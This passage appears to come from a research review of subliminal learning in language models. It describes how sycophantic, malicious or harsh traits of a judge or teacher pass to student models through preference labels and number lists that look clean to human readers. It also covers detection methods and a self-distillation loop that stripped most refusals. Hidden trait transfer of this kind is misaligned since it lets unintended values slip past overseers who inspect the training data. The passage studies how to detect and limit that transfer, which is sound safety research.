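Inspecting the seed data and the labels can't establish that a value is absent. A student model that shares the judge's weights may learn a trait from preference pairs that contain no usable information about it for a human reader or a different model. The same pairs may also have little effect under one training method and a strong effect under another. So even when the labels seem to people to leave a value open, a particular model may still learn it from them.

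A model can sometimes be used to find a trait that a reader can't see in the data. Given enough data, no other prompt should predict a dataset better than the system prompt that shaped it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) therefore search for the prompt under which the original model assigns the data the highest probability. On number lists from Qwen teachers that each preferred a particular animal, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the right animal. When they instead gave another language model examples of the data and had it propose prompts, none of 20 attempts named the right animal.

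The method also identified the animal in datasets that hardly affected Llama students. The trait appeared in those students when Hu and colleagues changed how they were trained, for example by adjusting only the numbers that represent each word. A student's apparent lack of a trait is therefore weak evidence that its training data are clean.

Hu and colleagues tried the search on preference data too, using pairs selected by a model that had been prompted to be sycophantic or malicious. For almost every student model, at least one of three searches produced a prompt that revealed the trait, though others produced irrelevant text. The method was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a change to its internal activations instead of a prompt. A successful search is good evidence that a trait is present, but the method can't rule one out.

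Kim and Choi propose checking the judge before training. Researchers can have the judge score the student's own lists under prompts for opposite traits, then calculate whether the difference in scores would change the student. In the experiments on rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness, the three combinations with the weakest predicted effect showed no transfer. The check covers only the traits that researchers think to test.

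### What a model could pass on to itself

In all of these experiments, the researchers first gave the judge the trait by prompting it, fine-tuning it or altering its activations. Subliminal learning therefore explains how a trait can pass to another model without appearing in the text, but not how the trait could arise in the first place. The same is true of abilities. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but the teacher had first learned the skill from labelled examples.

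If one model both writes and judges under the same prompt, the judge has no trait that the policy lacks. Magistrali and colleagues' score would then be zero for every list, because the two probabilities it compares would be identical. Such a loop could still strengthen a leaning the model already has, even through answers on unrelated subjects.

Training on a judge's labels could also change preferences as a side effect. In Kim and Choi's experiments, much of the change in each student's preferences didn't depend on which animal its judge was prompted to love. In one combination, the average student's odds of naming elephants over tigers more than doubled, even when the judge was prompted to love tigers. The judge's scores in that case were almost perfectly correlated with the student's own probabilities, so training mostly sharpened what the student already tended to write. Kim and Choi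 attribute the changes that were shared across judges to this sharpening, to learning the list format and to chance in sampling. Sharpening lists of numbers seems to have moved an unrelated preference in a direction that no one had chosen. But the judges' prompts all mentioned animals, and the experiments measured the probability of an animal's name in a fixed sentence, so we don't know whether a neutral judge would have the same effect or whether the change would show up in the student's actual answers.

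### A judge prompt that the policy never sees

In most self-labelling loops, only the judge reads the marking scheme or constitution. This resembles the setup where the effect is strongest, in which two copies of one model differ only in their prompts.

Training the policy on the judge's verdicts is meant to teach it the marking criteria. Hu and colleagues point out that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is a special case of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Training on the verdicts may therefore pass on more of the judge's prompt than the stated criteria. Suppose the prompt describes the judge as a strict examiner and asks for one point each for accuracy and relevance. The word "strict" might make the judge favour wording that the model associates with harshness. The policy could then become harsher towards grieving users,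 although no answer in the training data was harsh and no criterion mentioned harshness. That value would be absent from the seed data, but it would come from a word in the judge's prompt and the model's learned associations with that word.

Nobody has tested this in an ordinary self-rewarding loop, and there are reasons to expect a weak effect. The stated criteria should determine most of each verdict. These loops also usually ask the judge to write a score, whereas both judge studies found transfer using the probabilities the judge assigned to whole lists. When Magistrali and colleagues had a judge choose directly between lists, with its trait coming only from a prompt, they found no transfer in the expected direction.

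Labels made from the implicit reward are closer to the signal in those studies, because that reward compares the policy with a reference model, much as Magistrali and colleagues compared a prompted judge with a neutral one. Any change the seed training made to the model, including changes involving things that don't appear in the seed text, could affect labels on every subject.

Retraining the judge along with the policy might also matter. Magistrali and colleagues kept the judge's weights fixed, so the student could gradually come to match it. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge has the policy's latest weights plus its own prompt, so the policy may never match it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' self-distillation loop, where the teacher had the student's latest weights plus a short cue, the model lost most of its refusals. That loop didn't use preference labels, so it shows only that a small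 difference between prompts can build up into a large change that the prompt never mentions.

Researchers could check whether labels pass on an unstated trait by running a training loop under two judge prompts with identical criteria but different descriptions of the judge. They could then test the policy from each run on subjects that the training questions never raised.
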